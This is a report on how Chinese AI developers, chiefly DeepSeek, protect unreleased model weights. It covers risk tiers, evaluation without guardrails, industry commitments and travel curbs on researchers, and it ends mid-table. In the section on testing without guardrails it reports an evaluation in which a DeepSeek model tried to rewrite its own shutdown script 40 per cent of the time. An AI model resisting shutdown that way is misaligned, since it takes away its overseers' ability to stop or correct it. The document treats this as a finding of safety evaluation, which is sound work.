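Stealing a copy leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. A victim that does notice has little to gain from publicizing the theft. DeepSeek was reportedly preparing for a stock market listing in 2026, which gives it another reason to keep quiet about a theft before listing. Listed companies, however, usually have to report serious incidents.

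DeepSeek announced the January 2025 attack itself, but its users could already see that something was wrong. Most of the other cases became public through outsiders or leaks. ByteDance confirmed the sabotage about 11 weeks after the colleagues say they caught it, and only once the WeChat report had spread. The press reported the deletion in Beijing about 23 months after it happened, without naming the company. First accounts can also be incomplete. CPO Magazine observed that breaches often turn out to be larger weeks or months after the initial report, and the fuller allegations about the ByteDance case took two years to appear.

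The absence of a publicly known theft is better evidence that none has occurred if thefts usually become public. For illustration, if there is a 20 per cent chance that a company has lost unreleased weights at some point, and no theft has come to light, that chance falls to about 18 per cent if one theft in ten becomes public, and to about 2 per cent if nine in ten do. The first case is probably closer to the truth, because outside researchers seldom see the internal machines that hold unreleased weights.

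DeepSeek's longer list of known security failures may partly reflect closer scrutiny. The company's sudden rise drew the attention of both Wiz and NowSecure. Brian Krebs, who runs KrebsOnSecurity, told a reader that many apps neglect security but few top the download charts for weeks. A shorter list at Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax or Tencent would therefore be weak evidence that they protect their models any better.

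## What has DeepSeek said about protecting models it has not released?

DeepSeek has said very little publicly about how it protects its unreleased models. In December 2025, researchers at Stanford University found no information on its measures against the theft of weights. A year later, the company promised in a risk policy to protect its models from theft and unauthorised access. The policy also explains when DeepSeek would refuse to publish a model's weights. Press accounts of the policy describe in some detail the tests a model has to pass, but they mention no specific measures for protecting one that fails. DeepSeek's actual practices may differ considerably from what it has disclosed.

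### Stanford's transparency index

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose. Indicator 56 in the December 2025 edition is worth either one point or zero, and a developer earns the point by disclosing what it does to prevent the theft of model weights. DeepSeek scored 0 because the assessors found no such information, according to CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*.

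Developers can earn points on this index with short answers. Stanford gives a sample answer for each indicator, often only a sentence or two. For example, a developer can pass the web crawling indicator by naming its crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. DeepSeek scored 0 on that as well. Someone had asked for the crawler's name on the company's GitHub page and received no answer.

DeepSeek earned only 4 of the first 15 points, which all concern training data. Two of the four were for explaining in general terms how and why it filters its data, but it lost the next point for not explaining how it carries out the filtering. Less can therefore be inferred from its silence about weight theft than from the same silence at a company that disclosed nearly everything else.

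The index measures disclosure, not security. A developer could keep its weights on machines with no internet connection and still score 0 because it did not disclose this, and another could earn the point by publishing a list of controls that its staff ignore. Developers have good reason to withhold some details, since a plan of their defences would help an intruder. But DeepSeek could disclose how many employees can copy its weights, or which outside firm last tested its defences, without helping an intruder much.

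### Earlier promises

DeepSeek made a general promise before Stanford's assessment when it signed China's AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Less than two months later, Wiz found the company's log database open to anyone.

In an undated user guide, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, DeepSeek describes its approach as one of "openness, transparency, and security". The last word may not refer to information security, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. DeepSeek may mean harmless answers, secure servers or both. The passages that Stanford CRFM quotes from DeepSeek's disclosures about its training data mostly concern safety, such as filtering out violence and hate speech.

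DeepSeek may also have done more than it disclosed. In September 2025 DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had quietly evaluated its systems for frontier risks, the severe dangers that the most capable models might pose. The scope and date of the evaluation were unknown, and DeepSeek did not comment. Experts cited in the same article attributed this discretion to the Chinese authorities' wariness about AI risks, which leads companies to withhold such information for fear of damaging market confidence. If they are right, DeepSeek's silence on weight security could have political and commercial causes as well as technical ones.

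### The policy of December 2026

On the evening of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* in the Transparency Center on its website. By the next day it had disappeared, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which described the contents from copies users had saved. Guancha gave no reason for the removal, which no other outlet seems to have reported. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy or may only have been correcting the file.

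The fullest press account is 程's (2026) *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, written for the technology news site Zhidongxi. It describes the policy as DeepSeek's internal framework for assessing and managing risk. The published document is only a summary, so DeepSeek may have a longer internal version that says more about security.

DeepSeek concentrates on four kinds of risk:

- Cyberattacks, in particular a model's ability to carry them out on a large scale.
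- Chemical and biological weapons, where a model might make any stage easier, from design to use.
- Harmful manipulation, which means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few people whose decisions have major consequences.
- Loss of control, in which an AI system's goals drift and people can no longer reliably steer it, change it or shut it down.

In each area, the evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question matters because, as Liu (刘) reports, DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to.

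### How the tiers work

DeepSeek sorts each model into one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with the closed frontier, the leading models then available only through their developers' services. It assigns the tier separately for each risk area, not by an overall benchmark ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

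| Tier | Model's ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, safeguards and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

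DeepSeek uses five red lines, each marking a level of danger it considers unacceptable. They come from a framework by two other Chinese organisations, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Guancha reports that the analysis covers the environment in which people would use the model, the source of the threat and the capability the model would supply. For cyberattacks, this might mean asking whether a criminal gang with ordinary skills could use the model to break into a hospital's network.

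At L2, DeepSeek also has to favour safeguards that keep working after release, and to consider publishing in stages.

A model's tier depends on how it compares with the strongest open-weight model and the closed frontier, so it can change as other models improve. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of cyberattack skill and the closed frontier is at 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 80 would be in L3. If the frontier reaches 90 six months later, the model drops to L2, and if another developer then releases an open-weight model that scores 85, it drops to L1. DeepSeek might therefore withhold a model for months rather than years, which would greatly shorten the time it has to keep the weights secret. Press accounts do not mention whether DeepSeek would reassess a model it had refused to release.

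Under this arrangement, a careless competitor that published a dangerous model would raise the open-weight reference point for everyone, and DeepSeek could then publish a slightly less capable model without a red-line analysis. According to 程, the company records each release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which might reveal this problem. The rule is stricter when DeepSeek itself has published the strongest open-weight model in some area, because any more capable successor in that area starts in L2.

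### Testing without guardrails

DeepSeek approves the hosted service and the open weights separately, so it can put a model online, with filters on its own servers, while keeping the weights private. Before it publishes any weights, it must test the model in all four risk areas without those filters, because a downloaded copy lacks them.

The filters can make a large difference. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a Concordia AI evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 per cent of the time with them. This was probably the assessment of V4-Pro-0813 that, according to 程, DeepSeek commissioned and Concordia published on 25 November. A thief would also get the model without its guardrails, so tests without them are a better guide to the harm a theft could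 do than tests of the hosted service.

DeepSeek's tests may still underestimate how dangerous a model could be. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and press accounts of the policy do not mention testing a model after such retraining. Someone who downloads or steals the weights could then have a more dangerous model than the one DeepSeek tested.

### A worked example

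Take an invented model that matches the best closed models at cyberattacks but is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in the other three areas. It is in L3 for cyberattacks and L1 for everything else. The one L3 rating is enough to bring in the strictest conditions for publishing the weights, as ChinaTechNews reports, however harmless the model is in other respects. DeepSeek would then have to do roughly the following:

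1. Test the model without guardrails in all four areas.
2. Estimate the risk, recording how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, how uncertain the estimates are and why, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk.
3. Compare the remaining risk with the red line for cyberattacks, and record the safety margin between them.
4. Ask the ethics committee to approve publication.

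The marginal contribution would probably be the hardest part of this record to write. Attackers could already pay to use equally skilled closed models, but the developers of those models can filter requests and suspend accounts. Neither control would apply to a downloaded copy, so DeepSeek would have to judge how much harm these controls currently prevent.

If the committee approved, DeepSeek would publish the weights with a model card, a document describing the model. The card has to confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results (including any from outside evaluators), and explain the decision to publish.

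If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it does not go ahead with the release. It may instead pause it, substitute a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to ifeng's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). The hypothetical model could still be used commercially as a hosted service, with its weights withheld, if DeepSeek decided that its filters reduced the risk enough.

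The committee that would make this decision has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. They can invite outside experts, but nobody has reported that these experts can vote. ChinaTechNews adds that the staff who evaluate models must be organisationally independent of those who manage releases, which would help protect evaluations from commercial pressure. This detail needs confirming, because no other account mentions it and the same article places DeepSeek in Beijing instead of Hangzhou.

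### Guarding a model that fails

If DeepSeek refuses to release a model, it still holds weights that it considers too dangerous to publish. The policy covers their security, at least in principle. 程 reports that DeepSeek undertakes to protect its models and their supporting infrastructure against the systemic risks of unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft of model parameters. This may be the company's first public promise about weight theft, since Stanford found nothing on the subject a year earlier. DeepSeek treats such theft as a possible cause of systemic risk, not only as a commercial loss.

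The promise is very general, however, at least as the press has reported it:

| Question about a refused model | What press accounts of the policy contain |
|---|---|
| Where does DeepSeek store the weights? | Nothing specific |
| Who can read or copy them? | A promise to prevent unauthorised access, with no method |
| How does it guard against insiders? | Nothing specific |
| How does it prevent or detect theft? | A promise of cybersecurity protection, with no method |
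| Whom does it tell after a breach? | The ethics committee receives reports of serious incidents |

The last entry comes from Guancha, which does not explain what counts as a serious incident, though a theft of weights presumably would. The report would go to a committee inside the company, and the press accounts mention no commitment to inform a regulator or the public.

DeepSeek's promise doesn't specify a method, so outsiders would struggle to prove that the company had broken it. If DeepSeek promised instead to meet a particular RAND security level, or to have an outside firm test its defences every year, customers could at least ask for the results. The general wording still has some value, because regulators and customers could ask after a theft what DeepSeek had done to keep its promise, and its security staff can cite the promise when they ask for funding.

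After a refusal, DeepSeek would still need to secure the original model, whichever of the three measures it took. Pausing the release or substituting another version leaves the dangerous weights in existence, and removing a capability normally produces a new set of weights alongside the old one. The original could be stolen until DeepSeek deleted every copy, including backups and training checkpoints. No account of the policy mentions deletion, and DeepSeek would have commercial reasons to keep the original, which could be a useful starting point for its next model.

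A model whose weights DeepSeek has decided not to release needs more protection if it is offered online than if it stays in storage, because the company has to load the weights onto every group of machines that serves the model to customers. In early 2025 DeepSeek moved machines between serving users and training models, so keeping a withheld model strictly separate would have meant changing how it ran the cluster. It has not disclosed whether it has made that change since.

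It is also unclear whether the ethics committee includes the people who protect DeepSeek's servers. The Chinese accounts list an *anquan* team among the committee's members, which could specialize in model safety, information security or both. A committee without security specialists could refuse to publish a model with little idea whether the company could keep it secret.

Two days before DeepSeek published its policy, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they would slow their work to strengthen weight security and alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended (程). Nobody has reported a similar slowdown at DeepSeek.

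### DeepSeek's case for openness

DeepSeek opens the policy by saying it will keep publishing weights, and it does not treat openness itself as a risk. It argues that open weights speed up academic research and economic innovation and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves. Organisations that run a model on their own machines can keep control of their data and depend less on any single provider. Security teams can adapt a downloaded model to their own needs, and programmers can build new safety tools around it.

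The argument about data is strong, and DeepSeek's own record supports it. A company that ran R1 on its own computers in January 2025 had no reason to send its conversations to DeepSeek, so they would not have been in the database that Wiz found. But few organisations can afford the hardware for the largest models, and the rest have to trust a hosted service.

Openness reduces the number of secrets that DeepSeek has to keep, but it does not protect the models that remain secret. If the company has built its security around short waits before publication, the policy could suddenly require it to protect a model for years. The models that fail the test will also tend to be the ones that thieves most want, since DeepSeek would be withholding them for their unusual abilities.

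### Doubts about enforcement

Most published criticism of the policy concerns whether DeepSeek will apply it strictly. The company relies on expert judgement, sets no fixed numerical limits, and does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin (ChinaTechNews). Without a number, the people recording the margin can decide how wide or narrow it is. 程 also asks how DeepSeek would quantify the margin and whether it will continue testing without guardrails. Guancha asks how the company will rate its next important model and how much of the assessment outsiders will see.

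In DeepSeek's defense, nobody has a reliable scale for measuring how close a model is to enabling a catastrophe, and a precise limit based on a poor test could give false confidence. A full account of the safety margin might also show attackers what the model does best. But DeepSeek could address both concerns by letting an outside evaluator read the confidential record and publish a verdict. It has already paid Concordia to assess one model, so it evidently accepts some outside scrutiny.

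Enforcement is even harder now that DeepSeek has removed the document, because the company could dismiss a copy saved by someone else as out of date. Unless DeepSeek restores the document or explains the removal, outsiders cannot be sure which version, if any, is in force.

The first test of the policy may be V4.1-Pro, which DeepSeek was reportedly trying out in November. If DeepSeek follows the policy, the model card will contain the confirmation statement and the reasons for publishing the weights, and anyone will be able to check the card for both. A model that DeepSeek decided not to release at all, even as a hosted service, would be much harder to check on. DeepSeek promises a model card with each release, so it would not have to publish one for an unreleased model, and people outside the company might never learn that the model existed or had been stolen.

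## What do Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent and other Chinese developers disclose?

In a September 2026 speech, a Tencent vice-president outlined how the company keeps model files from leaking. Comparable statements from Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax are hard to find. The measures that Tencent and Moonshot announced that autumn mostly concern harmful use of models by customers rather than theft. Some of these companies have also signed voluntary security commitments, but they have published very little about how they carry them out.

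### Tencent's account of its defences

Tencent vice-president Zhu Dianjun said at a forum in Jinan on 15 September, during China's national cybersecurity week, that the company uses isolated security zones for training. He said it separates the computing resources that clean data, train models and run them for users, to prevent leaks of training data and model files (赵, 2026, *腾讯朱殿君：模型能力越强，安全责任越重*, China Science Daily).

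This kind of separation, which DeepSeek apparently lacked in early 2025, would make it harder for an intruder to get from a public-facing server to unreleased weights. But Tencent still has to copy a finished model from the training zone to the machines that answer customers. The report of the speech doesn't mention who at Tencent can move the files or who has to approve the transfer.

Zhu described a trusted execution environment for the machines that serve users. This protected area of hardware keeps a program's data hidden from other software, and often from the machine's own administrators. Zhu presented it mainly as a way to protect users' privacy, but it could also protect weights if Tencent decrypts them only inside the protected area.

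Tencent also restricts its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent needs separate authorisation for each tool and leaves a record of what it does. Tencent also aims to stop anyone storing keys in plain text; Wiz found plain-text keys in DeepSeek's logs. 赵's article describes no similar rules for employees, but an agent with wide access to a company's systems poses much the same risk as a human insider.

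This account comes entirely from a Tencent executive who went on to promote the company's security products, and it includes no test results or outside review. It is still more specific than DeepSeek's promise to prevent theft, because an auditor could check whether the separate zones exist.

Tencent still needed such defences for 16 days after launching Hy4, its newest flagship model, because it had not yet published the weights. At the launch on 4 November, Tencent (2026) announced that the weights would follow within days. It published them on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

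Tencent released Hy4's weights with a system card, a document about the model's safety that covers evaluation methods, test results and known risks, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026). The same article reports that Tencent has now published the weights of every language model it has released in the Hy series. The only Hy language model weights it still has to protect are therefore those of models it has not yet launched.

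### Safeguards inside the weights

Tencent limited Hy4's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content to make the model less useful for cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Moonshot had announced a similar measure on 24 October for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about three trillion parameters. It removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the tasks it practiced for rewards in reinforcement learning (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). About a week before Moonshot's announcement, China had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware.

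Such measures limit the harm a theft can cause, but don't prevent the theft. A thief can get around the company's filters, but the stolen model still has the gaps in its training. The thief could try to fill them with further training, which would take data, skill and computing power.

Moonshot measured the effect of its risk-reduction measures with an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, and a similar version without them scored 90.5 per cent. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so the measures slowed the growth of Moonshot's models' hacking ability but did not reverse it.

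The comparison also implies that Moonshot had a second, unfiltered set of weights that was better at hacking than the set it planned to publish. Moonshot intended to release K3.1 Pro by 4 November, 11 days after announcing it. The unfiltered version would still need protection from theft after the release, when anyone could download K3.1 Pro. It may have been only a partly trained model made for the test, and Moonshot may have deleted it afterwards. AsiaOne's article does not mention what happened to it or how Moonshot protects its unreleased weights.

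A full copy would at least be slow to steal, taking almost three days over a connection of 100 megabits per second.

### Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax

The American nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index*. The summer 2026 edition says that both the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models and the group's security team work on safety. The security team may well protect the machines that hold Qwen's weights, but the summary of Alibaba's progress doesn't describe the team's duties. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* says that Alibaba may use conversations from its Qwen Chat service, with identifying details removed, to improve its models. Some user records may therefore end up in the training data, where Alibaba would also need to protect them.

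The institute found that Z.ai has some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents, and measures against threats from models used inside the company. It did not grade MiniMax, Moonshot or Tencent.

The table below draws on company statements, press reports and the institute's summary. "None reported" means that no such measure appears in these sources. The company may still have one that it keeps private or describes only in a technical document that the press did not cover.

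| Developer | Protecting weights | Limiting staff access | Monitoring insiders | Reporting breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Isolated training zones; trusted hardware for serving users | Permissions for each tool, but for AI agents | Activity records, but for AI agents | None reported |
| Z.ai | None reported | None reported | None reported | Some incident-response arrangements |
| Alibaba | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
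| Moonshot | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| MiniMax | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

### What stock exchanges require

Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Tencent and Alibaba have traded there for years. Companies that list must warn investors about material risks. These warnings are poor evidence of security, because lawyers almost always include a passage on cyberattacks and data leaks, however careful the company is.

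The rules on incidents are more useful. A company listed in Hong Kong must disclose price-sensitive information as soon as reasonably practicable, and the theft of a valuable model could qualify. If the company already planned to release the weights for free two weeks later, investors might hardly react to the theft, so the company might not have to announce it. Silence would be much harder to justify if the company had kept the weights private and was earning money from the model as a hosted service.

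Because Alibaba's shares also trade in New York, American rules require it to describe each year how it manages cybersecurity risks and who oversees the work. The requirement applies to the whole company, so Alibaba could comply with a general account of its shopping and cloud businesses without mentioning Qwen's weights. Moonshot is privately held and has no comparable duty to public investors.

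### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Among other things, they promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insider threats to protect proprietary and unreleased weights. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only one of the 16 from mainland China. MiniMax appears to have joined later.

Signatories also promised to publish, before the next summit in February 2025, a safety framework explaining how they would handle severe risks. Z.ai still had none on 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. Z.ai may have kept its promise about weights, but a framework would have been the obvious place to explain how.

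METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, compares 12 AI safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists the security of model weights among the elements they share. The frameworks come from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and South Korea's Naver, and none is from a Chinese developer.

China's AI Industry Alliance, an industry body with government backing, launched its AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. Seventeen companies initially signed, including Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek. The commitments cover data security, the security of computing infrastructure, safety testing and transparency. Keeping the infrastructure commitment would require a company to protect the machines that hold its weights, but the wording lets each signatory decide how. The alliance has since revised the text. No signatory is known to have reported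 how it protects weights under these commitments.

Neither set of commitments is legally binding, and a signature proves little about a company's security, as DeepSeek's open database showed.

### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-supported research institute, have written a more detailed guide that developers can adopt. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, now in version 2.0, is meant to help developers identify, assess and reduce severe risks.

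ChinaTechNews reported that DeepSeek's policy refers to the framework's red lines, but a company can adopt the red lines without any particular method of protecting weights. No Chinese developer appears to have announced that it follows the framework on security.

The framework's analysis of environment, threat source and capability nevertheless shows why theft matters to a risk assessment. Moonshot presumably tested its unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro in a controlled environment, with its own researchers as the users. If someone stole the model, its capability would stay the same, but a criminal or a foreign state would be using it without supervision. An assessment that covers only a model's planned use can therefore underestimate the risk if the company's security is weak.

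### The European Union's Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is far more precise about security. Companies can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, those that could pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

A company that signs this chapter agrees to protect such a model, and the machines it runs on, from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. It has to specify which attackers its defences should stop, including insiders. The recommended measures, which a signatory can replace with others that work equally well, include:

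- keeping a register of every device and location that holds the weights
- encrypting the weights in storage and in transit
- limiting and reviewing which people and programs can reach them
- running background checks on staff who can read or alter them
- having outsiders test the defences regularly

Signatories also agree to send the EU's AI Office a first report on any serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

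METR (2025) gives an example of what this might look like in a company's own document. It is written for an imaginary developer and includes encryption among the protections for unreleased weights. METR based it mainly on the Code but cautions that it may not fully comply.

Under the Code, a company's duty to protect a model ends when it publishes or securely deletes the weights. The Code also exempts any model less capable than one that anyone can already download. Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro would therefore exempt signatories' weaker models, including those of Moonshot's competitors. A Chinese developer that signed would still have to protect any model more capable than the best public one, from training until it released the weights. For Hy4, that period could have included the 16 days between its launch and the release of its weights.

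The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer. But DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 lists the same three dangers as the Code in almost the same words, so the company probably borrowed the wording. Press accounts of the policy don't mention any measures similar to the Code's detailed ones, or anything like its five-day deadline.

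A company that has not signed the Code must still comply with the Act. Any provider that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, even if it publishes the weights. But "adequate" is a loose standard, and a company that has not signed must find its own way to show compliance.

### Grades from outside reviewers

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies, three of them Chinese, using evidence on 37 indicators. The grades follow the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 points and an F is worth 0.

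| Company | Overall grade | Points | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (highest) | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral (lowest) | F | 0.33 | F |

These are not security grades. None of the 37 indicators is named for the protection of weights. The nearest is probably "risk treatment", one of four indicators behind the grade for safety frameworks, which also covers everything else a company does to reduce risk. The institute adds that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety.

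Like the scores in Stanford's index, the grades depend on how much a company discloses. Reviewers used public material and a questionnaire, which Z.ai answered but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. DeepSeek's grade does not reflect its risk policy, which the company published six months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

The institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at any of the three Chinese companies and urged each to publish a policy. This criticism does bear on security, because employees are often the first to notice that a file server is open to the wrong people or that a colleague is copying data. Without a channel they trust, they may keep quiet, or they may go to the press or social media, as someone apparently did in the ByteDance case.

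## Who is barred from travelling, and what can such a bar protect?

Some leading AI researchers and executives in China reportedly need official approval before they travel abroad, and in early 2025 DeepSeek's parent company was reportedly holding some employees' passports. These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and neither the companies nor the government has confirmed them. A travel bar makes it harder for a foreign company to hire someone, or for a foreign government to question them. It does very little to stop anyone copying a model's weights, because someone in China can send them abroad over the internet.

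### How the restrictions grew

In early March 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, though they could still go. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* lists three fears behind the advice: travellers might leak sensitive information, American companies might buy valuable technology, and foreign authorities might detain executives as diplomatic leverage. The last fear has a precedent, since Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, in 2018 at the request of the United States.

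Later that month The Information reported that DeepSeek staff had given up their passports. It cited three anonymous sources, according to The Verge's *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports*. According to NDTV's account of the story, High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was keeping the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, so that they could not leave the country without approval. The stated reason was that these employees knew things that might count as trade secrets or even state secrets.

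Three sources is a respectable number for a company that then had about 130 employees, but readers cannot tell whether the sources worked there or had heard the story from others. None of the retellings adds another source.

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported a much broader measure. According to people familiar with the matter, government agencies were requiring some staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before any trip abroad. The agencies had informed a mix of startup founders, researchers and executives, chosen for their importance to the country and not only by rank or employer. Some engineers at private companies already had to report their travel plans, but they did not always need permission.

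China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state-owned companies, but applying the practice to private companies was unusual.

On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chipmaking executives now also needed approval to travel, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). Two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several people about the requirement, and the government planned to add more names over time. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026) noted that Bloomberg did not describe a complete ban and that it was unclear whether every restricted person's family was covered.

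Two days later, *中國收緊AI人才出境管控* (2026), in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao, cited its own source, an executive at a well-known AI chip company. He said that he and other staff with access to secrets had been unable to travel freely for several years and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. His spouse and children could still travel, and his children could apply to study abroad. He is one anonymous person, and his company may not develop models at all, but his account supports the general picture and suggests that the rule on families did not yet apply everywhere.

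Some articles wrongly date DeepSeek's travel restrictions to 2026. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, published in May 2026, says they began "earlier this year", but also places them shortly after the release of R1, which was in January 2025. The error makes the restrictions look like a sudden reaction to events in 2026, although DeepSeek's had been public knowledge for more than a year.

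The same article cites Bloomberg for the claim that researchers at other private companies are handing their passports to their employers, but Bloomberg's May report mentions that practice only at state-owned companies. The evidence that private developers other than DeepSeek hold their researchers' passports is therefore weak.

### What nobody has confirmed

It is unclear who decided to hold DeepSeek employees' passports. The Decoder leaves the question open. ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees* describes High-Flyer as acting under compulsion, while Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* attributes the confiscation first to the government and, a few lines later, to High-Flyer. All three draw on The Information's report, so their differences probably reflect how each writer read it. The reporting is clearer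 about the 2026 approval requirements, which Bloomberg's sources said government agencies had imposed.

*In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026), a law firm's commentary on China's new border rules, distinguishes an employer's custody of travel documents from a formal exit ban. Custody is generally an internal matter for the organisation. Immigration officers enforce an exit ban at the border, even if the employer has given permission to travel.

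The number of people affected is also unknown. The Next Web mentions several thousand researchers but gives no source for the figure, and Bloomberg said it was unclear how broadly the restrictions would apply, or to which roles.

No one has published a written rule that requires AI staff to seek approval. China published new border rules on 31 July 2026, and they took effect on 15 September. Article 4 lets government departments stop a citizen from leaving if the person has broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Song and Guan conclude that the authorities may not use this power against someone solely because of their occupation or employer, and that the regulation creates no completely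 new system of exit approvals. The approvals Bloomberg described must therefore have another basis, perhaps an older power to stop people whose departure may endanger national security, or informal instructions.

Article 6 makes exit bans harder to count. The authorities normally have to give the banned person written reasons, but they can withhold notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. A researcher might therefore not learn of a ban until reaching the airport.

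Officials have addressed the published regulation but not the reported lists. The National Immigration Administration said the rules would not affect ordinary tourism, study or business trips, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, gave a similar assurance in an online post, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Neither statement confirms or denies that some AI staff need approval, and both came before the report about families. The industry ministry, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer Bloomberg's questions in May. There seems to have been no official response to the September report.

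### Investors, recruiters and the founders of Manus

The Decoder reports that in March 2025 officials in Zhejiang, the province where High-Flyer is based, were also screening potential DeepSeek investors before letting them meet the company's management. NDTV makes the stronger claim that the government was taking a direct role in deciding who could invest. The Decoder's more limited account is safer to rely on.

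Such screening has some value for security. Investors normally ask about unreleased products, costs and plans before they commit money, so a competitor or a foreign agency could learn a lot by posing as one. Screening became more important in April 2026, when DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time and, according to The Information, Tencent and Alibaba were in talks to invest. Nobody appears to have reported whether officials screened the participants. If Liang Wenfeng's leaked remarks from that July were genuine, any screening probably failed to keep investor talks private.

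In late April 2026, several government agencies also told leading AI companies, including Moonshot AI and ByteDance, to refuse American capital in new funding rounds unless they had clearance, according to The Next Web.

The evidence about recruiters is weaker. Noqta, a small technology site, repeats a claim that Zhejiang officials told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek, but it does not identify who made the claim. The claim deserves little weight until a stronger source supports it.

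The Manus case differs because the authorities reportedly acted against named people during an investigation. The AI company began in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta tried to buy it for about $2 billion in December 2025. While Chinese regulators investigated the sale, the authorities barred two of the co-founders from leaving the country, according to a Financial Times report cited by Bloomberg. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note from a Japanese export-control organisation, dates the reported ban on the chief executive to March 2026. In April, after a national-security review, the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

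The exit bans kept two founders within reach of the investigators but could not bring back code or know-how already in Singapore. By late September, Newtalk reported, Meta had started to separate the two companies' operations and data systems, which did more to protect the technology than the exit bans could.

The sale of Manus to Meta probably did not cause the travel restrictions at DeepSeek, because those restrictions became public about nine months before Meta's offer. Bloomberg's sources said in May that the wider restrictions were not necessarily linked to the sale either.

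### Which routes a travel bar closes

A travel bar restricts a person's movement, so how much it protects depends on whether the secret has to travel with a person. Model weights can be sent as files, and so can know-how that is written down in documents. The rest of the know-how is in people's heads.

| Route out | Effect on know-how | Effect on weights |
|---|---|---|
| A job at a foreign company | Large, while the person stays in China | Small |
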